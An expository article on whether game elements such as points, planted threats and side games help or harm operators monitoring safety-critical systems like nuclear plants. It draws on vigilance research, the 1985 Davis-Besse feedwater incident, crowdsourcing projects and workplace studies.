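# Gamification in Safety-Critical Work

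## What is gamification, and what does a machine supervisor do?

Gamification is the use of game elements, such as points, rankings or invented hazards, in an activity that is not a game. Employers, teachers and software companies use it to make dull tasks more engaging. A website that needs labels for its photographs can award a point for each label. If someone answers carelessly to earn points, the result is one bad label that the next visitor can correct. A power company could also award points to the people who watch a nuclear reactor's displays, but a serious fault may not appear for years, and a careless answer when it does could wreck the plant or kill people.

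### What counts as gamification

The word "gamification" came out of the digital media industry around 2008 and spread from late 2010. By 2011 vendors were selling badges, points, levels and leaderboards as a layer that clients could add to existing software. *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (Deterding, Dixon and colleagues, 2011) gave the usual academic definition, "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts", which is narrower than everyday usage.

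The definition leaves out complete games. A complete game with a serious purpose, such as teaching managers about logistics, is called a "serious game". Training simulators also fall outside the definition. A simulator reproduces the plant or the aircraft so that a trainee can practise on it, which requires no game element, although an instructor who ranks the trainees by score has added one. The definition also leaves out hardware and software that merely come from the games industry. Deterding and colleagues point out that people have long used game controllers as input devices for other purposes. For example, a soldier may steer a robot with a console gamepad, but this adds no game element to the work.

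Deciding what counts as a game element is harder. Feedback, time pressure, ranks and teams appear in both games and ordinary workplaces. Deterding and colleagues count the elements that most games have, that people readily associate with games and that matter to play, and they admit that this leaves "much room for debate". They still prefer it to the definition by Huotari and Hamari, who described gamification as a rules-based layer of feedback and interaction that enhances a core service. That definition would include a touchpad for ordering snacks in a cinema. A control-room alarm with a countdown is therefore not gamified just because games have countdowns. Users can also turn an application into a full game by adding one informal rule or shared goal, so two operators who bet on who will clear more alarms have gamified their shift without a designer's help.

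Four kinds of design matter for safety-critical work, where an error can kill, injure or cause irreversible damage. Scores and rankings are the most familiar. The operator earns points or sees their place in a table of colleagues. A planted threat is a fictional hazard placed among real material, such as the image of a gun added to the X-ray of a harmless suitcase. It works like a hidden enemy that the player must find, which is among the most characteristic elements of games, though managers who use planted threats as a test may not think of them as a game.

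Side games fill idle time. Betz and Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, described an experiment on boredom whose subjects could play a video game about operating a nuclear power plant. A side game fits the definition of gamification only loosely, since the operator may be playing a complete game, but it does add a game element to the shift. Lastly, game-style displays make the real work look like a game. Chao (2001) modified the shooting game Doom so that each program running on a computer appeared as a monster. Wounding a monster slowed the program down, and killing it ended the program. The monsters attacked one another more often than Chao expected, which made the computer prone to crashing.

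Any game element gives the operator something extra to do. *Task models based gameful design as a mean to increase engagement* (Martinie and Palanque, 2022) uses the Mackworth clock, a laboratory stand-in for monitoring jobs, as an example. A green dot advances one step every second. At irregular intervals it jumps two steps, and the operator must notice and press a button. Martinie and Palanque first automate one task by having the screen show the dot's previous position, so the operator doesn't have to remember it. Because the easier job might leave the operator less attentive, they then add a game element that has the operator keep the mouse pointer on the dot while a counter shows the time on and off it. In their analysis, the pointer adds as many tasks as watching the dot did. They expect the added workload to keep the operator focused on the main goal. It may well do so, but the counter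 rewards following the dot, and an operator could follow it perfectly through a double jump without pressing the button.

### What a supervisor does during a shift

Operators of this sort supervise a machine that mostly runs by itself, which engineers call supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) for the US National Research Council, the human sets the starting conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer controls the machine continuously. The name comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The simplest example in the book is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop the doors from closing automatically. A reactor crew does the same sort of thing through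 many more layers of machinery, and no one on the crew can be aware of everything happening at once.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. Keeping operators alert matters in the middle of this cycle, which can be divided into smaller steps. The operator monitors the machine, detects that something is wrong, diagnoses the problem, intervenes through the automation and, if that fails, runs the equipment by hand.

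All of this happened within half an hour at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reconstructed the events from interviews with the crew, and its training chapter *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008) retells them. When the midnight crew took over, the plant was running at 90 percent power, with nearly all the major controls on automatic and no tests under way. They spent the first hour on panel checks and routine readings. By 1:35 a.m. one of the two reactor operators had gone to the kitchen for a snack, and the other was at the desk studying for requalification exams. The shift supervisor was in his office doing paperwork.

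The assistant shift supervisor came back from a break and noticed that feedwater flow was falling. The steam generators boil this water to carry heat away from the reactor. One of the two main feedwater pumps had tripped, or shut off automatically. Others heard its turbine winding down and hurried to the control room. Twenty-one seconds after the trip, an operator who had come from the kitchen was speeding up the second pump. Nine seconds later, the safety systems shut down the reactor.

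A reactor gives off heat even after a shutdown, so the crew still needed water to cool it. The shift supervisor heard the steam safety valves open again, knew from experience that this was unusual, and searched the panels for a reason. The main valves on both steam lines had closed, which left the second pump's turbine without steam. The crew suspected that a particular safety system had closed them and looked up for its alarm, but the alarm lights were dark, so they had to reason from earlier events at the plant.

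One operator then decided to trigger the emergency feedwater manually, before the automatic system did. He got permission, went to a back panel with five identical sets of buttons at knee height, and pressed the wrong two. Those buttons signalled a broken steam line at both steam generators, so the automation cut both off from the emergency water, as it was designed to do. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later.

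The correction should have reopened two valves, but they stayed shut, and by then both emergency pumps had tripped. By 1:44 the crew could do nothing more from the control room. Operators ran to locked rooms deep in the plant and opened valves by hand. The assistant shift supervisor got a spare pump ready in about four minutes, a job that took other operators 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through it. For two hours, equipment operators ran one of the emergency pumps by hand. One turned a valve while another stood outside the room and relayed instructions by hand signals. The plant was stable by about 2 a.m., after twelve malfunctions.

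Very little of this was a failure of attention. Somebody noticed the first pump almost at once. The hard parts were working out what had happened and getting to the equipment. Awarding points for alertness is relevant to monitoring and detection, but it would probably have done nothing for a stuck valve or a confusing row of buttons.

Operators can also be busy during a quiet shift. The field studies in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000) followed reactor operators at two plants during normal running. The difficulty was usually picking out the relevant changes from a great many irrelevant ones, rather than spotting a subtle sign against a calm background. *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, which draws on more than 200 hours with 27 power-plant operators, describes how they coped, for example by suppressing meaningless changes on the display and making the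 important information stand out. Drone crews are closer to the popular picture of boredom. According to MIT News, their shifts can last up to 12 hours, and they spend most of that time watching and waiting. A game that keeps a drone crew occupied might give operators in a busy control room one more thing to filter out.

### Misses, false alarms and the response threshold

A person watching for faults can make a miss, which is a failure to report a real fault, or a false alarm, which is a report of a fault that isn't there. These terms come from signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, which *Beyond detection rate* explains for researchers on sustained attention. The theory treats evidence as noisy. For example, a gauge flickers a little in normal operation, and a real leak may at first look like one more flicker. The operator reports a fault only when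 the evidence seems strong enough.

How often an operator misjudges whether there is a fault depends on two separate factors. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the operator can tell a fault from normal operation. The response threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the operator needs before reporting a fault.

A change in either sensitivity or threshold can raise the number of faults caught. Suppose an operator used to catch seven faults in ten and now catches nine. He may have learned to read the gauge better, or he may have started to report every flicker, in which case his false alarms will also have gone up and his sensitivity will be unchanged. Somebody who pressed the alarm button at every reading would catch every fault and have no sensitivity at all. A count of detected faults therefore cannot show whether a game element made anyone more alert. The threshold is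 also easier to shift by accident than sensitivity, because a score is a payoff and people can adjust their threshold to the payoffs for hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains.

The night at Davis-Besse included a miss of this kind. At 1:51 a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and did not fully close. The indicator in front of the operator showed only that the controls had commanded the valve to close. Another instrument measured the flow through the valve, but he did not check it, and he judged from a steady water level that the valve was shut. As a precaution, he closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak he did not know about. Sensitivity depends on the display as well as the person, and rewarding vigilance would not have made that indicator more informative.

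### What makes the stakes high

We can compare the stakes of different tasks by asking how rare the critical event is, whether anyone can undo an error, and whether anyone else would catch it in time. The term "high stakes" is too vague for this comparison because it usually means only that something terrible could happen.

Someone labelling photographs finds something to label in nearly every picture, but a reactor operator may work for years without a total loss of feedwater. This rarity matters partly because people tend to get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It also leaves almost no real faults to score, so points mostly have to reward something else, such as the number of checks or the speed of routine replies, and operators may get better at that instead.

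A website can delete a bad label, and the owner of a crashed computer can usually restart it, but errors in a nuclear plant can be harder to undo. Pressing the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse looked just as reversible, and according to the NRC chapter, the mistake would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked properly. But the equipment failed, and people had to open the valves by hand. Stepping in unnecessarily can also be hard to undo. The crew's last resort was to force water through the reactor and let it escape through open vents. The shift supervisor knew that this would release radioactive coolant inside the containment building and close the plant for days, so he held off and waited for the pumps.

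The nuclear industry can make a strong case that its backups would catch an error. "There are backups to backups to backups," Brandon Reyes, an NRC inspector, told Government Technology in *Redundant Backup Systems Are Keeping Nuclear Plants Safe*. Davis-Besse partly supports this, since a colleague noticed that the wrong buttons had been pressed and a spare pump supplied water. But one mistaken action disabled both emergency water supplies, and the plant then had the kind of combination of failures that, according to the NRC chapter, plant staff usually dismiss as incredible. Analysts later estimated that the most likely path from that night's failures to core damage had a probability of about 0.5 percent, which is low given how much broke but uncomfortably high for a reactor.

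The answers depend on the task, so they can differ within one workplace. The operator studying at the desk at 1:35 a.m. had a low-stakes task, because a wrong answer to a practice question harms nobody, and points for right answers might have helped him learn. Monitoring the panels around him was a high-stakes task. If the points had kept his eyes on the book while a reading changed, the quiz would have become high-stakes too.

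## Why is it hard to watch a machine that rarely fails?

In the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The crews were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the first systematic laboratory experiments on it. Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching, which matters for gamification because a game that helps a bored operator could harm an exhausted one.

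### Mackworth's clock

Martinie and Palanque's green dot descends from Mackworth's apparatus, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

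*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the problems of tank crews, reports that observers' accuracy in detecting skips fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Observers who took the break recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried giving people something else to attend to. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when it came. Another group had a second board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to be on high alert and expect more signals then. This had no effect. The danger zone resembled a hazard that a game designer might invent, so the result is slight evidence against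 assuming that a dramatic story keeps people alert. The effect of the telephone call is harder to interpret because the call both encouraged the observers and interrupted a dull task. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth found that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline.

### How large and how general is the decline?

According to the National Academies chapter, the decline in vigilance is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. A game that starts in the fourth hour of a shift would therefore come too late to prevent the decline, though it might still reverse it.

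The size of the decline in detection is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection of stationary signals fell quickly but only slightly. It fell further for moving signals, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Some observers did much better during the watch than in the test meant to measure their normal level.

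Studies of complicated displays have produced conflicting results. In one experiment described in the National Academies chapter, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Operators in a control room with hundreds of indicators may therefore miss signals throughout a shift, rather than miss more of them as the shift goes on.

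The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decline in vigilance by making people keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) reply in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that people also got worse at noticing critical events in studies of automated driving and military surveillance. But they also cite a study of mammogram readers, whose sensitivity did not fall over time. Missing a cancer has serious consequences, so stakes may affect motivation, though one study of one profession cannot establish that. Hancock's objection is also weaker for a reactor operator than for a laboratory volunteer, because the operator's job requires watching for hours on someone else's orders.

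Researchers also dispute what declines. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis by See and colleagues (1995) of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed a fall in sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues (2016) suspected that many such falls were artifacts of how sensitivity is calculated. Observers in these experiments make very few false alarms. If they start to require more evidence before reporting a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, so their calculated sensitivity drops.

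To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and gave one group some misleading words for other animals, which produced enough false alarms to measure. Comparing only the targets with the misleading words, they found that the response threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Other researchers objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature. McCarley and Yamani (2021), using a different method, found a loss of sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses, in which the observer fails to respond at all. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method found only the higher threshold and the lapses. Those two effects now have better support than a general loss of sensitivity, and a game would have to address each differently. Prompting someone to look back at the screen might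 end a lapse, but it wouldn't necessarily lower their threshold.

### Is watching too dull or too hard?

One explanation is that the task is monotonous and bores people. Their attention drifts to their own thoughts, and they carry on mindlessly. Hemmerich and colleagues call this the underload account. In its favour, people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and in some experiments they do better when they have a second task.

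The overload account, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews set out in 2008, is almost the opposite. In this account, watching is harder than it looks because the observer has to keep making a difficult judgement with very little to go on. This is stressful and uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replace them. In support of this view, performance in several experiments declined more steeply when the task was more demanding, and sleep loss made the decline worse.

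Mackworth's break doesn't show which account is right, since half an hour away from the clock would help a bored person as well as a tired one. The two accounts differ on what happens when the operator gets more to do. Suppose a power company adds a quiz that appears between checks of the gauges. The quiz could keep the operator awake and at the panel if his mind was wandering. But if watching the gauges was already draining him, the quiz would use up more of his limited attention and leave less for the gauges. He would look busy either way, so the manager couldn't tell from that whether the quiz was helping.

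Both accounts may be right at different levels of demand. Luna and colleagues found in 2022 that detection declined under low and high mental load but held steady in between. Hemmerich and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, acknowledge that this result does not always replicate. The National Academies chapter likewise reports that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level and then made things worse. If a useful middle level exists, a designer would have to find it for each job and probably each person, and that level could change when the plant gets busy.

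A third explanation is the opportunity-cost model, which Hemmerich and colleagues also review. In this model, people's mental resources stay constant, but they keep comparing the current task, not necessarily consciously, with more rewarding things they could be doing. If this is right, the choice of game matters more than the amount of work it adds. A side game would be a bad remedy because it puts a more rewarding alternative beside the gauges. A reward for watching the gauges would at least make that task more attractive, provided it depended on real watching.

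### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's observers had a skip to report every couple of minutes. An operator whose machine works well gets far less practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this is a consequence of automation itself. Designers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the computer is working. The person also keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to include emergencies.

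Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". Mackworth's results don support a weaker claim, since his observers got worse but went on detecting skips. Her advice to use an automatic alarm still holds if people miss only some rare faults, but someone then has to notice when the alarm isn't working. The Davis-Besse crew had this problem when they looked up for an alarm and found its lights dark.

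Bainbridge also considered ways to make operators pay attention. The classic method is to have them log readings, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Under a scheme that gives a point for each logged reading, an operator could therefore earn every point and still miss a gauge that was slowly going wrong. She was just as wary of artificially raising the computer's failure rate to give operators more to detect, because they would stop trusting it. Planted threats can avoid this problem if they don't interfere with the automation.

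The job Bainbridge describes is "very boring but very responsible", and operators lose the skills it requires while doing it. Someone who has only watched for months may be clumsy when the process behaves strangely and they have to take over. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much people value their skill. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was out of the question. This would use the actual work to relieve boredom and would maintain a skill the operator might need, which most games would not do.

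In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) apply Bainbridge's warnings to people who oversee AI systems. They suggest that designers consider when an AI system should monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

Operators can also miss faults because they trust the automation and turn to other work. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it can happen without boredom. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it with a simple flight simulator. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while the computer checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the computer missed.

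*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), published a year earlier by the same research group, describes an experiment of this kind in more detail. In it, 24 adults monitored four gauges with a total of 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People with the changeable computer were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. People with a steady computer did much worse, and it made no difference whether the computer caught 14 or 9. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with a steady computer improved but still did worse than the others.

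The researchers had told both groups to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so the instructions probably encouraged some neglect of the gauges but cannot explain the difference between the groups. The researchers think that people with a steady computer formed an early view of how well it worked and stopped checking.

In the 1993 paper, participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability was steady. They became complacent when they also had tracking and fuel tasks to do. Boredom does not easily explain this, since monitoring alone was presumably duller. A side game could have the same effect as the extra tasks by giving the operator something else to do while the automation seems to be working.

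The experiment does not show what happens on a long shift, because each session lasted only 30 minutes and the computer missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes while it was running. A reactor operator might wait years for the automation to miss one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not prevent it.

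### Rare targets are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets appear rather than how long someone has been watching, so it could affect a screener in the first minute of a shift.

*The vigilance decrement* describes an early experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) in which observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report any row with one slightly larger disc. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When these targets were more common, observers made more correct detections and also more false alarms, so they were readier to report a target. Being less ready to report rare targets is reasonable up to a point, because if almost every flicker on a gauge is harmless, the next one probably is too.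 But missing a rare fault in a dangerous plant can do far more harm than a false alarm.

The same reasoning may explain part of the vigilance decrement. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 studies and argued that observers start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. They need not be bored or tired for this to happen. The National Academies chapter also cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals became rare. This gives some support to the use of planted threats.

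Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. Across millions of searches, detection fell steeply as items became rarer, and players did extremely badly on the rarest ones. Boredom is not a likely explanation, because the players had chosen to play and had other items to find. Rarity seems to cause misses even in a game. The players were not professional screeners and missing a gun endangered nobody, so the exact rates may not carry over to an airport. The data also can't show whether the same people would have done even worse with a plain version of the task.

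### Is boredom itself a hazard?

Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied boredom more directly, in a job much like that of a drone crew. Participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for nearly a third of it but looked back at the task at regular intervals, and so scored only 1 percent lower. People could therefore be distracted and still perform well, at least when the vehicles could wait for them to return.

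Still, there is a serious argument for gamification. If boredom causes operators to miss faults, a company's choice to keep its monitoring screens plain can contribute to an accident, just as a distracting game can. It would then be unfair to demand proof that a game is safe while assuming that a plain screen is.

The argument holds only if plain screens leave operators bored. That describes Cummings's participants and real drone crews well, but it is less true of the reactor operators in the earlier field studies, who spent much of a normal shift sorting relevant changes from irrelevant ones. A company should find out what its operators are doing before deciding that they need entertainment.

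Gamifying monitoring work to reduce misses assumes that boredom causes them. This is probably true in some jobs, but the evidence is weaker than commonly believed. As a watch goes on, people's minds wander more and they detect fewer signals, but both changes could result from tiredness or from learning that signals are rare. Experiments in which extra demands improve performance are better evidence, but in other experiments extra demands make it worse. People who are busy or enjoying themselves can also miss faults because they trust the machine too much or because faults are rare, and a more entertaining screen would not remove either cause.

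The claim that a plain screen is not neutral holds up best. It supports doing something about boredom, but a game is only one option. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, and Bainbridge's spell of manual control would give operators useful practice. A company should compare a proposed game with these remedies as well as with a plain screen. Gamification is most likely to help where neither remedy is available, such as on a long patrol with no relief crew and nothing for the operator to control by hand.

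## Why does gamification suit low-stakes tasks?

Most of the evidence that gamification works comes from tasks very unlike a long patrol, such as labelling photographs, sorting galaxies and assembling Lego, where a mistake does little harm. The results are often good, but much of the accuracy in the labelling and sorting projects comes from having many people answer the same question, which is rarely possible in a control room.

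### Labelling pictures and sorting galaxies

The best-known success is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). The online game paired two strangers at random, showed them the same picture and gave them points when they both typed the same word. They could not communicate, so the easiest way to match was to type something about the picture. Once a pair agreed on a word, it became taboo for that picture, and later pairs had to find another.

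In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 images. More than 80 percent came back on another day, and 33 people played for over 50 hours each. Fifteen people who had never played then rated the labels on 20 of the images. On average, they said they would use 85 percent of the labels to describe the image, and they thought fewer than 2 percent were unrelated to it. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

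The ESP Game is a complete game, so it fits the definition of gamification only loosely, and von Ahn and Dabbish did not compare it with a version without points. It does show that people will label pictures for fun, and label them well when that is the easiest way to score. The designers still expected cheating. For example, a large group could arrange to type "a" for every picture, which they planned to detect from a sudden drop in the time players took to agree on a label. They thought some cheating was acceptable for image search. At the time, Google's first result for "car" was a map of Chicago, so a few meaningless labels would hardly make search results worse.

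Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested that people might one day watch security cameras as a game and alert somebody to illegal activity. This would be much harder to gamify because a warning about a break-in is less useful if it arrives late, whereas a photograph's label is just as useful a month later.

Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers to sort photographs of galaxies by shape. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues reported in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) that about 100,000 people had made more than 40 million classifications, an average of 38 for each galaxy. The results matched those of professional astronomers more than 90 percent of the time in most comparisons. The votes in *The Galaxy Zoo Catalogs for the Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA) Survey* (2024) also agree broadly with expert judgements. However, Lintott and colleagues describe no points or rankings, so Galaxy Zoo is weak evidence for gamification,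 even though it is good evidence for using crowds.

Reviews of gamified crowd work provide more direct evidence. Morschheuser, Hamari and colleagues concluded in *Gamified crowdsourcing* (2017) that game elements had generally increased participation and the quality of work. When the tasks were all alike, designers mostly used simple points and leaderboards.

### Factories and classrooms

Results from manufacturing are mixed. *Gamification's impact on manufacturing* (Liu, Huang and Zhang, 2018) tested a smartphone app that added game elements to manufacturing jobs and found significant gains in motivation, job satisfaction and operational performance. *Gamification in Manufacturing Work*, by Kloep, Hug and colleagues, compared gamified and ordinary assembly tasks with 89 participants. The gamified group more often reported flow, or full absorption in a task, but performed no better. Engineers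 at West Virginia University added progress bars and badges to a Lego assembly task. Their findings suggest that gamification would make factory workers more productive and motivated but also more stressed, according to *WVU study shows treating work like a game drives results* (WVU Today, 2024).

A game element can also improve one part of the work at the expense of another. *Goldilocks conditions for workplace gamification* (2020), a study of bolt-tightening at Hyundai, cites an experiment by Funk and colleagues in which a gamified system made assembly faster but less accurate. In *A case study on gamified interventions for team cohesion in factory work*, researchers gave factory teams feedback on their performance and personal profiles of their colleagues. The feedback and profiles mainly drew attention to the aspects of the work that they explicitly addressed. This may suit a factory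 that knows which aspect needs attention, but a plant operator's next fault could appear on any of several hundred indicators.

The largest body of research is on students and usually reports Hedges' g, the difference between the gamified and ordinary groups measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means the average student in the gamified group does better than about 69 percent of the ordinary group, if scores follow a bell curve. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three earlier meta-analyses, which put the effect on learning at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.56.

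Estimates for motivation vary more. Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education*, found an effect of 0.38 across 11 studies (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.66). *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* gives 0.65 for school pupils, but results differed so much between studies that the average is little help in predicting the effect of any one design.

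These averages are probably somewhat too high. *Gamification in asynchronous online learning* (Treve, 2026) repeatedly found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, although the overall finding held up under further checks. Ratinho and colleagues could compare groups only after the course, because many studies had no consistent measure from before it, so some of the difference may have existed already. Even so, it would be hard to explain away all of these results, and gamification probably helps students a little. But learning more over a term is very different from an operator's task of noticing one bad reading in a year.

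### Does the effect wear off?

Novelty could explain part of the benefit, because people often try harder at something new. *Continuous learning at work* reports that gamification typically has a "novelty effect" whose gains soon disappear. Hanus and Fox (2015), cited in the Hyundai study, found that interest in a performance-focused design faded quickly.

An experiment on Wikipedia suggests that some effects of gamification last. *Power and Pitfalls of Gamification* describes how the researcher Jana Gallus gave some volunteers awards for their work. Recipients were 20 percent more likely than the others to volunteer again the next month, and 13 percent more likely to be active a year later. Novelty probably does not explain an effect that lasts a year. However, an award from a community is also a form of thanks, which may matter more than its resemblance to a game.

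Many experiments are too short to show whether interest in gamification lasts. Kloep and colleagues, for example, followed their participants through five assembly runs. Crowd projects can cope with fading interest because they can recruit new people or remind the old ones. When Galaxy Zoo emailed newsletters to its volunteers, the rate of classification rose and stayed higher. A plant, however, has to rely on the same operators for years. At Hyundai in Korea, half the workers had more than 20 years' experience, so a scheme that worked for three months would help for only a small part of a career.

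### Why a crowd can afford mistakes

Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question about a picture, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right. They add up to 94.2 percent, so the majority is wrong less than 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single player, even though no one has become better at the task. A points scheme that makes a few players careless does little damage here, because the others outvote them.

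This gain depends on people making different mistakes. If all five are wrong about the same pictures, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as one person. In an intermediate case, everyone gets the same tenth of the pictures wrong, but their other errors are independent. The majority is then right about 89 percent of the time, and adding voters could not raise that above 90 percent.

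Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had a shared bias of this sort. They reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, and Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in a companion paper also titled *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the excess was real. They showed volunteers mirror images, which should have reversed it, but the volunteers still favoured anticlockwise. The researchers concluded that anticlockwise spirals were probably slightly easier to recognise or record, so more of them reached the 80 percent agreement needed for the final sample. They did not think that dozens of people had pressed the same wrong button for any one galaxy. When they kept only galaxies that met the threshold both before and after mirroring, they had exactly 739 spirals of each kind.

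*On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) found that this bias persisted even among galaxies on which every volunteer agreed, so more votes would not have removed it. But the researchers had months to notice the problem and test for it, and nobody was harmed in the meantime.

They could also set aside the difficult cases. The comparisons with astronomers drew mainly on galaxies with at least 80 percent agreement, which made up only about a third of the total. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015), a related project, volunteers and experts chose the same answer for 74 of 100 test images, and many of the disagreements were over complicated ones. An operator cannot leave out two thirds of the readings just because they are hard to interpret.

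A lone operator who is right 80 percent of the time stays at 80 percent. Colleagues help if they can catch one another's errors, as when somebody at Davis-Besse noticed that an operator had pressed the wrong buttons. More colleagues would have helped less with the relief valve there, since five people relying on the same misleading indicator would probably all have thought the valve was shut.

Majority voting can even make detection worse when faults are rare and each person misses most of them. If each of five operators independently catches 40 percent of faults, at least three of them will catch the same fault only 32 percent of the time. Acting on any single report would catch 92 percent of faults, but the plant would also have to act on every operator's false alarms.

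There may also be too few qualified people to take a vote. *Designing Gamification Concepts for Expert Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Tasks* (2024), by Toussaint, Warsinsky and colleagues, examines gamified ways to judge the explanations that accompany an AI system's decisions. Existing studies mostly used non-experts, but judging an explanation of a medical diagnosis may take a doctor, and doctors have little time for it. The paper also cites evidence that adding game features can jeopardise the evaluation. With 38 volunteers per item, this might be only a nuisance, but a hospital with one available specialist would have no other answers to compare.

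### Does it matter whether workers agree to play?

The ESP Game was voluntary, and bored players could leave, but employees usually can't leave a game at work. In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard (2013) tested what happens when managers impose a game, in an experiment with salespeople at a technology company that sold discount deals from local businesses. The experiment lasted 18 days, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Salespeople scored points in a basketball-themed contest by closing deals. A sale from a hot lead was a "layup" and earned few points, while a "jump shot" earned more, as strategy+business describes in *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*. A control group played no game.

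The effect depended on what Mollick and Rothbard call consent, meaning how far an employee embraced the game. Employees who consented felt more positive at work, while those who did not felt less positive. Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work* reports that performance fell slightly among those who did not consent, with no matching rise among the others. At best, the company got happier staff but no clear gain in sales.

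Mollick and Rothbard measured consent rather than assigning it, so the people who embraced the game may have differed from the rest in other ways. A follow-up laboratory experiment suggests managers may be able to influence consent, since people consented more when the game seemed legitimate and they had some sense of control. *Uncovering the dark side of gamification at work* (Hammedi, Leclercq and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in field experiments in retailing and telemarketing. Gamified work reduced employees' satisfaction, engagement and performance, but the harm depended on how willing they were to take part.

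It therefore seems wise to ask operators before gamifying their shift, and even wiser to let them refuse without penalty. Refusal is harder to protect in dangerous work, where a manager may take a low score as a sign of carelessness. Consent is also more limited there than in sales, because an operator can agree to have points on his own screen but can't agree on behalf of the people who live near the plant.

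### Play and its consequences

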